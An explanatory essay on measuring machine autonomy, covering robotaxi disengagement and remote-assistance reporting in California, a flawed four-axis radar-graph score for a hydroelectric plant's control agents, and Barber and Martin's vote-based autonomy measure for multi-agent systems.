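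The reports also left out commercial rides, the service that matters most to passengers. A company needs a deployment permit to charge for rides in California, and driving under that permit was exempt from disengagement reporting. Waymo's published rate therefore did not reflect how often its commercial service needed help.

### Two fleets on different roads

A raw rate of help requests can be badly misleading. In an invented example, Fleets A and B each drive 100,000 miles in a year and record every request for help. Fleet A works mostly in quiet suburbs and Fleet B mostly in a crowded city centre.

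| | Easy roads | Hard roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A: miles | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fleet A: requests | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| **Fleet A: requests per 1,000 miles** | **0.5** | **4.0** | **0.85** |
| Fleet B: miles | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Fleet B: requests | 6 | 200 | 206 |
| **Fleet B: requests per 1,000 miles** | **0.3** | **2.5** | **2.06** |

Fleet B asks for help less often than Fleet A on both easy and hard roads. It asks more than twice as often overall only because it drives 80% of its miles on hard roads, where both fleets need help more often.

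To compare them fairly, a city could apply both fleets' rates to the same mixture of roads. If half of the miles were easy and half hard, Fleet A would make (0.5 + 4.0) / 2 = 2.25 requests per 1,000 miles and Fleet B (0.3 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.4. Each company would have to report both its miles and its requests by type of road, and both fleets would need to have driven on both types. If Fleet A had driven only in the suburbs, the city could not calculate its rate for the centre.

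How often a fleet appears to need help also depends on the unit. A car that asks for help once an hour makes one request per 60 miles at freeway speed and one per 15 miles in slow traffic. Requests per mile may therefore rise when a regulator takes a fleet off the freeways, even if the software is as good as before. Requests per hour would avoid that problem. Requests per trip would be easier for passengers to understand, but would favor fleets that make shorter trips.

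### What counts, and who asks

Even on identical roads, two companies might count human takeovers differently. Suppose a test driver brakes for a pedestrian, and her company later runs a simulation in which the car stops by itself. One company might leave the event out, judging that safety did not require her to take over, while a more cautious one would report it.

Definitions of remote assistance vary as well. The British standards body, BSI (2023), includes advice to passengers and other road users, whereas SAE includes only advice to the vehicle. A call in which a remote worker directs a passenger to her pick-up point, for example, counts only under the British definition.

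A count also gives every event the same weight. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding error had shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. A shutdown like this counts as one disengagement, the same as when a driver calmly takes over to steer around a parked lorry that has confused the software.

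Companies that want a low intervention rate have a reason to discourage help. They can tell test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, or program a car to attempt manoeuvres for which it would previously have requested help. Either change would lower the rate but could make the car more dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. If it had stayed still until a person decided what it should do, she would not have been dragged, though its intervention rate would have been slightly higher.

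For this reason it helps to separate help that a car requests from help that someone imposes on it. Suppose two test cars each receive help ten times in 1,000 miles. The first requested it every time, while the second requested it twice and its safety driver seized the wheel the other eight times. The second car is more worrying, unless its driver was just nervous, because its software failed to detect eight situations it couldn't handle. A driverless car has no one to seize the wheel, so some of those eight failures would result in crashes or traffic violations. A drop in requests is therefore good news only if crashes and violations don't rise at the same time.

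Some interventions come from outsiders and are weak evidence of how well the cars drive. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can order companies to clear their cars out of an area within two minutes.

### The measures that replaced disengagements

The California DMV ended disengagement reports with rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the new metrics, some of which the state is phasing in. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, vehicle immobilizations and total miles for their tests. They must now also report all of these except hard braking for their commercial service.

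This is a large improvement in coverage, but each metric is narrower than a disengagement. A system failure counts when it forces a test driver to take over, which probably leaves out cases where the car chose the wrong lane but nothing malfunctioned. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes residential streets with lower limits.

*Vehicle immobilization* comes closest to measuring how much a driverless car depends on people. It means the car has stopped in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what they tried before sending someone, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

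A car that blocks a lane for five minutes, then drives off by itself after a remote assistant sends it a new path, does not meet this definition. The California Assembly Transportation Committee gives the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of immobilization, because Waymo's cars stopped in the road when traffic signals went dark. But it adds that the cars eventually completed their trips, and any that did so without a human driver would apparently not count. The new metrics will therefore show how often people have to drive or fetch a robotaxi, but not how often they have to advise it.

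In addition to the DMV's rules, robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from California's Public Utilities Commission, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

### Remote staff and the missing rate

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff help their cars. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* adds that Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information and that Tesla left the question out of its reply. Waymo claimed that better software had "materially reduced" its requests per mile, but it gave neither a starting figure nor a current one, so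 nobody outside the company can check that claim or tell whether the rate is low.

Waymo did give a staffing figure. As Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported, the company said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. This sets a rough ceiling on how much help the cars receive. If all the cars were on the road, and every agent spent every minute helping one car at a time, the average car would get help for

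70 / 3,000 ≈ 2.3% of the time,

or 1.4 minutes an hour. This is the same kind of figure as the NIST framework's intervention share. The true share is probably lower if all the cars are in service, because agents must spend some of their time waiting. If only half of the cars are in service, the ceiling doubles to 4.7%.

If Waymo's numbers are right, the ceiling is fairly strong evidence that people are not secretly steering its cars most of the time. Like any intervention share, it doesn't show whether the help comes as one long consultation or many short requests. It also leaves out the work of cleaning, charging and retrieving the cars, just as a drone pilot's hands-on time leaves out the work of the rest of the crew.

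Markey's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies reply that their systems can do all the driving safely without remote help, and all except Tesla say their remote staff do not drive the cars. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. That doesn't necessarily put its robotaxis below level 4, because SAE's standard allows a remote driver to move a level 4 car that has already reached a safe stop by itself. It would matter how often Tesla's staff drive the cars remotely and whether the cars have always stopped safely first.

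Both sides can be partly right. A car that always stops safely without help meets the definition of level 4, but a passenger who wants to reach the airport also needs it to start again. Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over if the connection to remote staff is too slow, which suggests the cars need them more to finish a trip than to avoid a crash.

The companies' reported delays vary widely. Waymo gave an average of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce, while May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no one has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A late answer usually just delays a car that has stopped for an empty bag, but it could be much more serious for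 a car in moving traffic.

The companies also said that their software would reject dangerous advice, but federal crash investigators have found at least one case in which it did not. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that remote help can cause errors as well as prevent them. An intervention rate would count that exchange the same as good advice about an empty bag.

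Markey has asked federal regulators to investigate remote operations and said in March 2026 that he was working on legislation. California already has a law on a related problem. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that the law requires stronger operator support from 2028. Companies may respond by hiring more people to rescue stuck cars. That would lower the number of cars per worker and make the fleets look less autonomous by that measure, even though the software would be the same and the streets would be clearer.

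## A hydroelectric plant's control software on a four-axis radar graph

Robotaxi companies keep their records of human help private, so outsiders can only estimate how much help the cars need. A power plant is easier to examine because its operators have a fairly short list of jobs, and an engineer can count how many the software has taken over. In *New Software Metrics for Evaluation and Comparison of Advanced Power Management Systems*, Foreman, Ragade and Graham (2016) based a measure of autonomy partly on such counts. They considered existing drone measures a poor fit because they focus on mobility, which matters little in a power plant.

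The software of a hydroelectric plant with three turbines of about 25 megawatts each received scores of 100% for operator independence, 100% for self-preservation, 75% for strategy and 75% for coordination. The four scores were drawn on a radar graph, with a reported total of 3.0. The usefulness of these numbers depends on what the operators did before and what the software does now.

### The plant and its agents

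The plant is the Markland station on the Ohio River in Indiana, which belongs to Duke Energy. Foreman and Ragade (2016), in *Coordinated Optimization at a Hydro Generating Plant by Software Agents*, describe the design of the software, which first appeared in a journal in 2009. Each turbine has two main settings. The *wicket gate* is the opening that lets the river in, and the *blade tilt* is the angle of the turbine's blades. The power of a turbine in megawatts is

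power = flow × head × efficiency / 11,810

where flow is in cubic feet per second and *head*, the drop in water level across the plant, is in feet. With a head of 33.5 feet and an efficiency of 90%, every 1,000 cubic feet per second produces about 2.55 megawatts.

The US Army Corps of Engineers runs the dam beside the plant and must keep the river upstream close to 455 feet above sea level. It tells the plant how much water to let through, and the plant must use exactly that amount.

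Before the agents were introduced, an operator entered a target flow for each turbine, and an ordinary controller moved the gate until the actual flow matched. A fixed lookup table set the blade tilt, with no adjustment for changes in the turbine's condition. Operators with time to spare sometimes adjusted the blades by hand and got more power from the same water.

Foreman and Ragade gave each turbine a software agent, a set of if-then rules that makes small corrections to the flow and the tilt. The agent searches past data for a tilt that produced more power at a similar head and flow. The agents also move water between turbines. They start from equal flows, give more water to the most efficient turbine and less to the least efficient, and stop before the plant's total power starts to fall. In one example this gained nearly 1 megawatt.

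That gain comes from a simulation. Foreman and Ragade had trouble getting access to the turbines, so they built a mathematical model from 200 days of plant data and tested the agents on it. The four scores are therefore predictions of how the design would perform, and nobody had yet observed it running the plant for a month.

### Four scores and a total

| Score | How the assessor finds it | Plant | Reason given |
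|---|---|---|---|
| Operator independence | Share of the operator's manual tasks that the software has taken over | 100% | It handles the gate and the blade tilt |
| Self-preservation | Share of alarms or types of failure that it handles automatically | 100% | It handles cavitation, vibration and overheating |
| Strategy | Judgment, with a table as a guide | 75% | It has a few strategies, with room for more |
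| Coordination | Judgment, with a table as a guide | 75% | It serves several users and is aware of the other turbines |

(*Cavitation* is the formation and collapse of bubbles in the water, which can damage the blades.)

Foreman and colleagues treat operator independence and self-preservation as *automation*, and strategy and coordination as *intelligence*. They define autonomy as automation multiplied by intelligence:

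total = (independence + self-preservation) × (strategy + coordination)

For the plant, this is (1 + 1) × (0.75 + 0.75) = 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, out of a possible 4.0.

Multiplying the sums gives a sensible result for the NIST group's washing machine. It has no strategy and does not coordinate with others, so it would score (1 + 1) × (0 + 0) = 0 even if it needed no help and coped with its own faults.

But within each pair, a higher score on one axis can fully make up for a lower score on the other. A program that does every routine task but handles no faults gets 1.0 for automation, and so does a program that does half of the tasks and handles half of the faults. If their intelligence scores are also equal, the two programs get the same total, although the first would run the plant only until a fault occurred.

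The total also grows faster than the scores. A program with 50% on every axis gets a total of 1.0, and one with about 87% on every axis gets 3.0. The second total is three times the first, but the second program hasn't automated three times as many tasks.

### What 100% leaves out

The perfect score for operator independence is based on only two controls, the gate and the blade tilt. Foreman and colleagues write that the turbines are "theoretically" fully automated. The older controller and lookup table already adjusted both, so the main work the agents took over from people was dividing the water among the turbines and fine-tuning the blades.

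People at the plant also had other work. Someone had to receive the flow figure from the Corps. In the new design, the Corps enters the figure on its own computer screen, which relieves the plant's operator but still takes a person. Someone also has to decide when to clear the screens that keep river trash out of the turbines. Clearing them requires an abrupt shutdown, which creates a backflow that pushes the trash away, and the plant loses some power each time. Foreman and Ragade propose a rule for choosing when to do this. An operator can also switch the agents on or off, which is a new task.

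If an assessor listed all five jobs (gate, blades, flow figure, trash and supervising the agents) and credited the software with three of them, independence would be 60% instead of 100%. The total would fall to (0.6 + 1) × 1.5 = 2.4. Neither list is wrong, but a vendor has a reason to prefer the shorter one because it gives a higher score.

The count also treats all tasks alike, so adjusting the blades every few minutes counts as one task, the same as clearing trash once in a while. The NIST framework's intervention share avoids this problem because it is based on time, which gives frequent or slow tasks more weight. For a plant that already has staff on shift, hours of work saved would probably be more useful than the share of tasks.

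The 100% score for self-preservation covers three kinds of trouble but excludes what Foreman and colleagues call "extraordinary trouble conditions", when a plant most needs a person. Leaving these out makes a perfect score much easier to reach. The assessor can also apply the formula to either alarms or types of failure, which can give very different scores.

The software can handle a large share of alarms but a much smaller share of failure types. In the 200 days of data, the three generators overheated, running above 180 °F for more than ten minutes, on 71, 24 and 199 occasions, or 294 in all. If, hypothetically, six more alarms had come from two rare faults that the software could not handle, it would have handled at least 98% of the alarms but only three of the five types of failure, or 60%. The share of alarms is more useful to a company that wants fewer night calls, while an insurer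 would care more about the share of failure types.

Neither figure measures how well the software handles a fault. When a generator overheated, operators typically cut its output by 5 megawatts until it cooled, and a program that always did the same would get the same 100%. The agent instead reduces the flow by 500 cubic feet per second, which lowers output by about 1.3 megawatts, waits a minute, and repeats the step only if the generator is still too hot. Foreman and Ragade estimate that this saves 0.55 megawatt-hours each time, or about 162 megawatt-hours over the 200 days, a little more than two hours of the plant's full output.

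Foreman and colleagues define self-preservation to include failing safely, but their formula counts only the problems the software handles. A program that detects a fault it can't fix and shuts the turbine down safely therefore doesn't score any higher for doing so.

### The missing quarter of the judgment tables

An assessor chooses the other two scores from descriptions:

| Score | Strategy | Coordination |
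|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | Many new goals or strategies, up to the theoretical limit | Full cooperation with all users and systems |
| 50–75% | Several new goals or strategies | Limited coordination with other systems, or between several users |
| 25–50% | No description | No description |
| 0–25% | One new goal or strategy | Aware of other systems, with little or no coordination |
| 0% | No improvement | Unaware of other systems, one user at a time |

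Both tables skip the range from 25% to 50%. This may be a slip, but it affects real cases. A program that exchanges a little information with one neighbouring plant does more than the second-lowest description covers and arguably less than the next one requires, so one assessor might give it 25% and another 50%.

Both of the plant's 75% scores lie on the border between two descriptions. The stated reasons, "a few strategies" and "some room" for better interaction, fit the lower one, which covers 50% to 75%. If a stricter assessor had given 50% for both, the total would be 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. The same software, with the same descriptions, could therefore score anywhere from 2.0 to the printed 3.0.

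The word "new" in the strategy column is another problem, because it makes the score depend on how good the old controls were. If a plant had poor controls, its new software could add many goals. Software that inherited an excellent set of strategies and kept them all would add nothing new and could score 0%.

Strategy at this plant can be measured more directly by electricity output. Foreman and Ragade estimate that better blade settings could add at least 0.5 megawatts at one turbine, or 2,190 megawatt-hours a year if that happened half of the time. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that the best past result at each flow is attainable again. A later meter reading could settle that, but it couldn't show that a score of 75% should have been 65%.

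### A polygon with half the printed area

Foreman and colleagues label the plant's radar graph with a total area of 3.0. Like the Draper Laboratory's graph for drones, it joins the scores into a polygon, but it has four spokes instead of three. Multiplying the polygon's height by its width gives exactly 3.0 only if independence and self-preservation lie on opposite spokes, making it 1 + 1 = 2.0 high, and strategy and coordination lie on the other two, making it 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 wide. Both other pairings give 1.75 × 1.75 ≈ 3.06.

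A rectangle 2.0 high and 1.5 wide does have an area of 3.0, but the polygon only touches the middle of that rectangle's top and bottom or, if its widest points are off-centre, some other point along each side. It fills exactly half of the rectangle. When the diagonals of a four-sided figure cross at right angles, its area is half their product:

area = (height × width) / 2 = (2.0 × 1.5) / 2 = 1.5

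The 3.0 is the product of the diagonals, which is twice the area of the plotted shape. The mistake is harmless as long as everyone makes it, because doubling every total leaves the ranking unchanged. But if one bidder used the published formula and another measured the polygon with a drawing program, two identical products would score 3.0 and 1.5.

### The order of the axes

A more serious problem is that the area depends on which scores sit opposite each other. Take two invented programs, with scores in the order independence, self-preservation, strategy and coordination. X has 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. It runs the plant alone but does little to improve it. Y has 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Four spokes can be arranged in three different ways, apart from rotations and mirror images:

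| Opposite operator independence | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.20 | Y |
| Strategy | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | X |
| Coordination | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | X |

The first row is Foreman and colleagues' arrangement. Some algebra shows why the winner changes. If p is the sum of one opposite pair and q the sum of the other, then

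p × q = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4

The first term depends only on the sum of all four scores, which is 2.4 for X and 2.2 for Y. The second term penalizes imbalance between the pairs. X has a large penalty in the first row because both of its high scores are in one pair, and no penalty in the other rows because each pair has one high score and one low score.

Foreman and colleagues could fairly reply that their arrangement isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the idea that autonomy is automation times intelligence. That works only if the axes are paired correctly. Handling a fault may well take intelligence, and the two are hard to separate at Markland. When one generator overheats, its agent gives up some water and the other agents take it, so the same rules serve self-preservation, strategy and coordination. A buyer who does accept the pairs can multiply their sums without drawing the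 graph.

With more spokes, the number of possible arrangements quickly becomes unmanageable. Porter and Niksiar (2018), in *Multidimensional mechanics*, give it as (N − 1)!/2 for N axes, so four axes have 3 arrangements, while the ten features in the drone ranking by parts would have 181,440. Porter and Niksiar, who compare materials such as bone and spider silk, choose the arrangement that gives the polygons the largest total area. Dorador (2025), in *Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison*, chooses the one with the smallest average jump between neighbouring spokes, which makes the shapes smoother.

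For X and Y, both rules give a different arrangement from Foreman and colleagues', and X wins under it. Either rule stops a vendor from choosing the order that suits its product. But both depend on the whole set of candidates, so adding two more bidders could change the arrangement and put Y ahead again. Dorador wanted to make graphs easier to read, not to make their areas a valid score.

Another solution is the *origami plot*, which Dorador describes as a radar graph whose area stays the same whatever the order of the axes. One way to do this is to add a spoke between each pair of neighbouring axes and mark a point on it at a fixed distance from the centre. The area then grows in proportion to the sum of the scores, so X beats Y by 2.4 to 2.2. However, this also removes the penalty for imbalance and gives every score the same weight, so the buyer could compare the products just as well by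 adding up their scores.

Researchers outside engineering have repeated this argument for more than a decade. Mosley and Mayer, in a 1999 discussion paper on labour markets, recommended the area of a radar graph as a composite score for a country's performance. Feldman (2012), in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objected that moving the measures to different axes can reverse the ranking of two places, or make one place's improvement look like a decline. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, a study of human behaviour that uses the area, admits this difficulty and says that its researchers deliberately put two measures on opposite axes to get a more symmetrical shape. In January 2026, *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* criticised another recent study that used the area, whose author seemed to know about the problem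 but to underestimate it.

### How people read the graphs

A buyer who ignores the printed total may still be misled by the graph's shape. *Off the radar*, an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, points out that only each point's distance from the centre comes purely from the data. The sides, angles and coloured area also depend on the order of the axes. In the article's example, a shape like an eight-sided hat becomes a triangle when the categories are reordered.

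Experiments confirm that the outline can distract people. In *The Influence of Contour on Similarity Perception of Star Glyphs*, Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 12 experts and 12 novices a small radar graph surrounded by eight others and asked which of the eight had the closest values. People found the task easier when the graphs had only spokes, without a line joining the ends. The line seems to draw attention to similar shapes, which may not have similar values. In a later experiment, gridlines and tick marks made people more accurate with outlined graphs but not with bare spokes.

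The order of the axes had a smaller effect in *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an experiment in which 15 students sorted sets of 50 small graphs into groups. Each graph had eight axes, with either similar or dissimilar measures next to each other. When all eight carried useful information, accuracy was about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both orders. When two were irrelevant, accuracy was 0.58 for the dissimilar order, which produced spiky shapes, and 0.52 for the similar order, which produced smooth ones. Most of the students preferred the smooth shapes, even though they did not sort them more accurately.

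*Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) compared radar graphs with two other circular designs for showing composite scores, a purpose close to that of Foreman and colleagues. One of the other designs was the flower-shaped chart used in the OECD's Better Life Index. The radar graph was the least effective and least popular of the three.

Radar graphs also have experimental support. Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues (2023), in *Kiviat Defense*, asked 40 people to find the items most similar to a target among 16 or 36 candidates. Filled radar graphs placed side by side led to fewer errors than bare spokes or *parallel coordinates*, in which each item is a line that crosses a row of vertical axes. This partly contradicts Fuchs and colleagues, perhaps because participants in the Fuchs study compared only nine graphs at a time. The side-by-side layout seems to matter. In a pilot with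 five people, radar graphs drawn on top of one another did worse than parallel coordinates, with 22% more error and 49% more time in the larger set.

Foreman and colleagues place their candidates side by side, and all four scores are percentages. This fits official US advice. *Radar Charts*, a guide from the public health agency CDC, recommends such graphs for showing strengths and weaknesses on a common scale. Foreman and colleagues also wanted managers without a software background to follow the comparison, and a graph may well help in a meeting.

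But most of these experiments tested whether people could spot similar items, while a buyer wants the best one. She also has far fewer numbers to compare. Three candidates with four scores each make a table of twelve entries, which she can read exactly in less than a minute. The graph is useful for showing at a glance where a product is weak, if it comes with the table and without a number for the area.

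### Three candidates without numbers

Foreman and colleagues finish by comparing three candidate programs for the same job. They draw three radar graphs and describe the differences, but print no scores. The second program cooperates better than the first but leaves more work to the operator. The third cooperates and handles faults better than the first, and is no worse than the first on anything else. It cooperates somewhat less well than the second.

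The third program scores higher than the first on two axes and at least as high on the other two, so it *dominates* the first, which can be eliminated. No choice of weights could rank the first above the third, as long as a higher score is an advantage on every axis. A dominated program's polygon lies inside the other one whatever the order of the axes, so this is one comparison that people can safely make by looking at the graph.

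Neither the second program nor the third dominates the other. The second is better at cooperation, while the third needs less from its operator and, going by the description, handles more faults. A plant that shares a river with several others and has staff on site day and night might do better with the second. A remote plant that a technician visits once a week needs the third. Combining the scores into a single total would hide this choice, because the formula would not account for the plant's circumstances.

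### Choosing in three steps

A buyer can use the four scores without relying on the total by setting minimum requirements, discarding dominated candidates, and weighing only what remains. Suppose a company wants software for a remote, unstaffed plant and has four bids. All names and numbers in the table are invented:

| Program | Independence | Self-preservation | Strategy | Coordination | Total |
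|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 2.70 |
| Birch | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 1.87 |
| Cedar | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 2.16 |
| Elm | 70% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 2.40 |

The company first requires a score of at least 80% for self-preservation, because nobody will be at the plant when a generator overheats at night. Alder fails, although it has the highest total by a wide margin. The company should set minimum scores before it sees the bids, or it may be tempted to lower them for a favourite. It should also name the faults that matter most, because a program could handle 80% of all faults and still miss the one that destroys a turbine.

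Next, the company looks for dominated programs. Cedar equals Birch on independence and coordination and beats it on the other two scores, so the company can eliminate Birch if the two cost the same and are equally easy to maintain. If Birch is much cheaper, the company should add a price column to the table before discarding it.

Complexity may deserve a column as well. Foreman and colleagues measure it separately from autonomy, by multiplying four quantities for each part of a program:

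complexity = readability × (decision points + 1) × inputs × outputs

Readability runs from 1 for simple rules to 3 for code that a person can understand only by working through a difficult procedure. For example, a short set of rules scores 1.25 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 30, and a small neural network with ten inputs and four outputs scores 3 × 1 × 10 × 4 = 120. The score includes readability because several people may maintain the software over many years, and operators may not accept a program whose actions they don't understand.

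If price and complexity are about equal, the choice is between Cedar and Elm. They have the same scores for self-preservation and strategy, so the company can ignore both. Cedar is ahead by 20 percentage points on independence, and Elm by 30 on coordination. With a weighted sum, Cedar wins if

20 × weight of independence > 30 × weight of coordination,

which means that independence has to be more than 1.5 times as important as coordination. The company doesn't need exact weights for all four scores. It only has to decide which side of 1.5 it is on.

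The company can make that decision more concrete by going back to the tasks. On an operator's list of ten tasks, Cedar would leave one to people and Elm would leave three. If the plant is two hours' drive from the nearest technician, those two extra tasks could mean many more trips. If there are also no other plants on the river, Elm's better coordination would be worth little, and the company would choose Cedar despite Elm's higher total.

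Before signing, the company should check how much its choice depends on the judged scores. The description that fits Cedar's coordination covers 50% to 75%, and the one that fits Elm's covers 75% to 100%, so Elm's lead could be anything from 0 to 50 points under these descriptions. At 50 points, Cedar is the better choice only if independence is more than 2.5 times as important as coordination. If the company is sure of that, it can choose Cedar whatever the exact percentages are. If it thinks the ratio is closer to 2, it should ask both vendors to demonstrate how their software shares water with another plant.

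## Software agents that share decisions with one another

A turbine's software agent at the hydroelectric plant may need no help from an operator but still depend on the other turbines' agents for water. Counting the operator's tasks would not reveal this dependence. Researchers who study *multi-agent systems*, in which several software agents share an environment, therefore wanted a measure that covers intervention by other programs as well as by people.

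Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, explain that freedom from human control is a suitable definition when one program serves one person. In a large group of programs, the user may be far removed from what any one of them does. Suppose the water company uses one agent to control the pumps, one to buy electricity and one to monitor water quality. The electricity agent orders the pumps off whenever power is expensive, and the pump agent has to obey. If no engineer has intervened for a month, all three agents still look fully autonomous when judged only by freedom from human control.

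### Independence from whom?

In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi analysed autonomy as independence from others, and Barber and Martin built on his argument. On this view, an agent is autonomous from or dependent on someone else for some purpose. Hrabia, Masuch and Albayrak (2015), in *A Metrics Framework for Quantifying Autonomy in Complex Systems*, describe a later version of the account in which autonomy is a matter of power, both internal (the agent's own abilities and resources) and external (the conditions under which it can act). The pump agent may have all the skill needed to fill a tank but be unable to do so without electricity. The account identifies this dependence but doesn't quantify it.

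Not everyone accepts that dependence reduces autonomy. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals from motivations such as hunger or greed. By this definition, a bank robber motivated by greed remains autonomous even when relying on a getaway driver, because the robber still chose the goal.

This version of autonomy has no degrees, because an agent either generates its own goals or does not. It would be little use to the water company, whose engineers set all three agents' goals. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation because it can be measured by degree.

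### A share of the decisions for each goal

Barber and Martin published such a measure in 1999. They define an agent's autonomy separately for each goal it actively pursues, as the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal "free from intervention by any other agent". A thermostat, for instance, keeps a room at a set temperature by itself but doesn't choose the temperature. Barber and Martin suggest that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more.

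They distinguish three ways another agent can intervene: by changing an agent's surroundings, by influencing its beliefs with information, or by helping determine its goals and tasks. Only the last counts directly in their measure. The pump agent keeps its full autonomy if it decides to close a tank after the quality agent reports contamination, but it loses some if the quality agent orders the closure.

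Barber and Martin leave beliefs out of the measure because an agent still has to interpret whatever it is told. This reason is less convincing when an agent has only one source of information. If the quality agent can get any tank closed by reporting contamination, it has almost as much control as if it could give orders, but the measure does not count it.

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, describe who controls a goal with three sets:

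- D, the agents that make the decisions
- G, the goal or goals that the decisions concern
- C, the agents that must carry out the decisions

An agent in C but not in D is *command-driven*, and its autonomy for that goal is 0. An agent that decides alone has an autonomy of 1, whether or not it commands others. Agents in *true consensus* share control equally, so each of three has one-third. When some agents have more influence than others, one can express their shares as votes:

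degree of autonomy for a goal = agent's votes / total votes for that goal

The votes below are invented for the water company's agents:

| Goal | Pump agent | Electricity agent | Quality agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tanks full | 6 votes (60%) | 3 votes (30%) | 1 vote (10%) |
| Pump when electricity is cheap | 4 votes (40%) | 4 votes (40%) | 2 votes (20%) |
| Flush contaminated pipes | 0 votes (0%) | 0 votes (0%) | 10 votes (100%) |

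The pump agent has the most control over filling the tanks but none over flushing the pipes, although its pumps do the flushing. For the flushing goal, D contains only the quality agent and C contains the pump agent.

Averaging across the three goals would give the pump agent 33%, the electricity agent 23% and the quality agent 43%. The quality agent scores highest because it alone controls flushing, which may happen only twice a year. To combine the goals, the company would have to decide how much each one matters, so Barber and Martin keep them separate.

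### Votes and actual control

An agent's share of the votes can differ from its share of control. Suppose the agents accept or reject each plan by a simple majority, which takes six of the ten votes. The pump agent has six, so it can decide how to fill the tanks no matter how the other two agents vote, but the measure gives it only 60%.

Any two agents can outvote the third on pumping at cheap times. The quality agent has half as many votes as each of the others but the same power to change the result. If all three had to agree, each could block any plan, and the number of votes would make no difference. The company therefore needs to know the voting rule as well as each agent's share of the votes.

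Martin and Barber leave that rule out of their description so that it can cover both voting and negotiation. They list veto power among the things a future version might represent. The current measure is most accurate when one agent decides alone or all agents have equal influence.

The votes also show only how much influence each agent is allowed to have, which may differ from how much it uses. If the electricity agent never objects to the pump agent's plans, it still has 30% of the vote on filling the tanks, even though the pump agent has made every choice. A log of whose proposals the group adopted would show how the agents used their votes.

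### Three radars and five arrangements

Barber's group at the University of Texas put these ideas into working software. *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) describes a demonstration in which agents control the radars of naval ships. Radars on nearby ships interfere with one another if their frequencies are too close. A person using a rule-based program may need hours or days to find good positions and frequencies for a group of ships, and conditions have usually changed by then. The agents could choose a different level of autonomy for each goal and make binding agreements about who would plan.

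Martin and Barber later simulated three ships with identical agents that tried to keep total radar interference low. To test how much the way agents share control matters, they compared five arrangements in 72 situations. The situations differed in whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense other ships' positions, which radars interfered with which, and how far apart the ships were. They ran each of the 360 combinations 200 times with different starting conditions.

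| Arrangement | Each agent's autonomy over its own radar | Situations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| All three decide alone | 1, 1, 1 | 44% |
| All three in consensus | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 13% |
| One commands the other two | 1, 0, 0 | 4% |
| One commands another, the third decides alone | 1, 0, 1 | 13% |
| Two in consensus, the third decides alone | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0% |
| No clear winner | | 26% |

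Giving every agent full autonomy was the best arrangement more often than any other, but it was best in fewer than half of the situations. The last two arrangements have the same average autonomy, two-thirds, yet one was best in 13% of situations and the other in none, so average autonomy would be a poor predictor of how well a group works.

The results reflect a trade-off between speed and coordination. An agent that decides alone can change its frequency in one step. A commander and its followers need two steps, because the commander has to send orders. Consensus takes at least three, for proposals, votes and action, but lets the agents share information and choose among several plans. When communication fails, agents that decide alone can carry on, while the others may keep waiting for messages.

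In a second experiment, the agents could switch arrangements as conditions changed. In each of 20 sequences of 27 situations, they had less interference than agents that kept any one arrangement or switched at random. This is good evidence that an agent shouldn't have the same degree of autonomy all the time.

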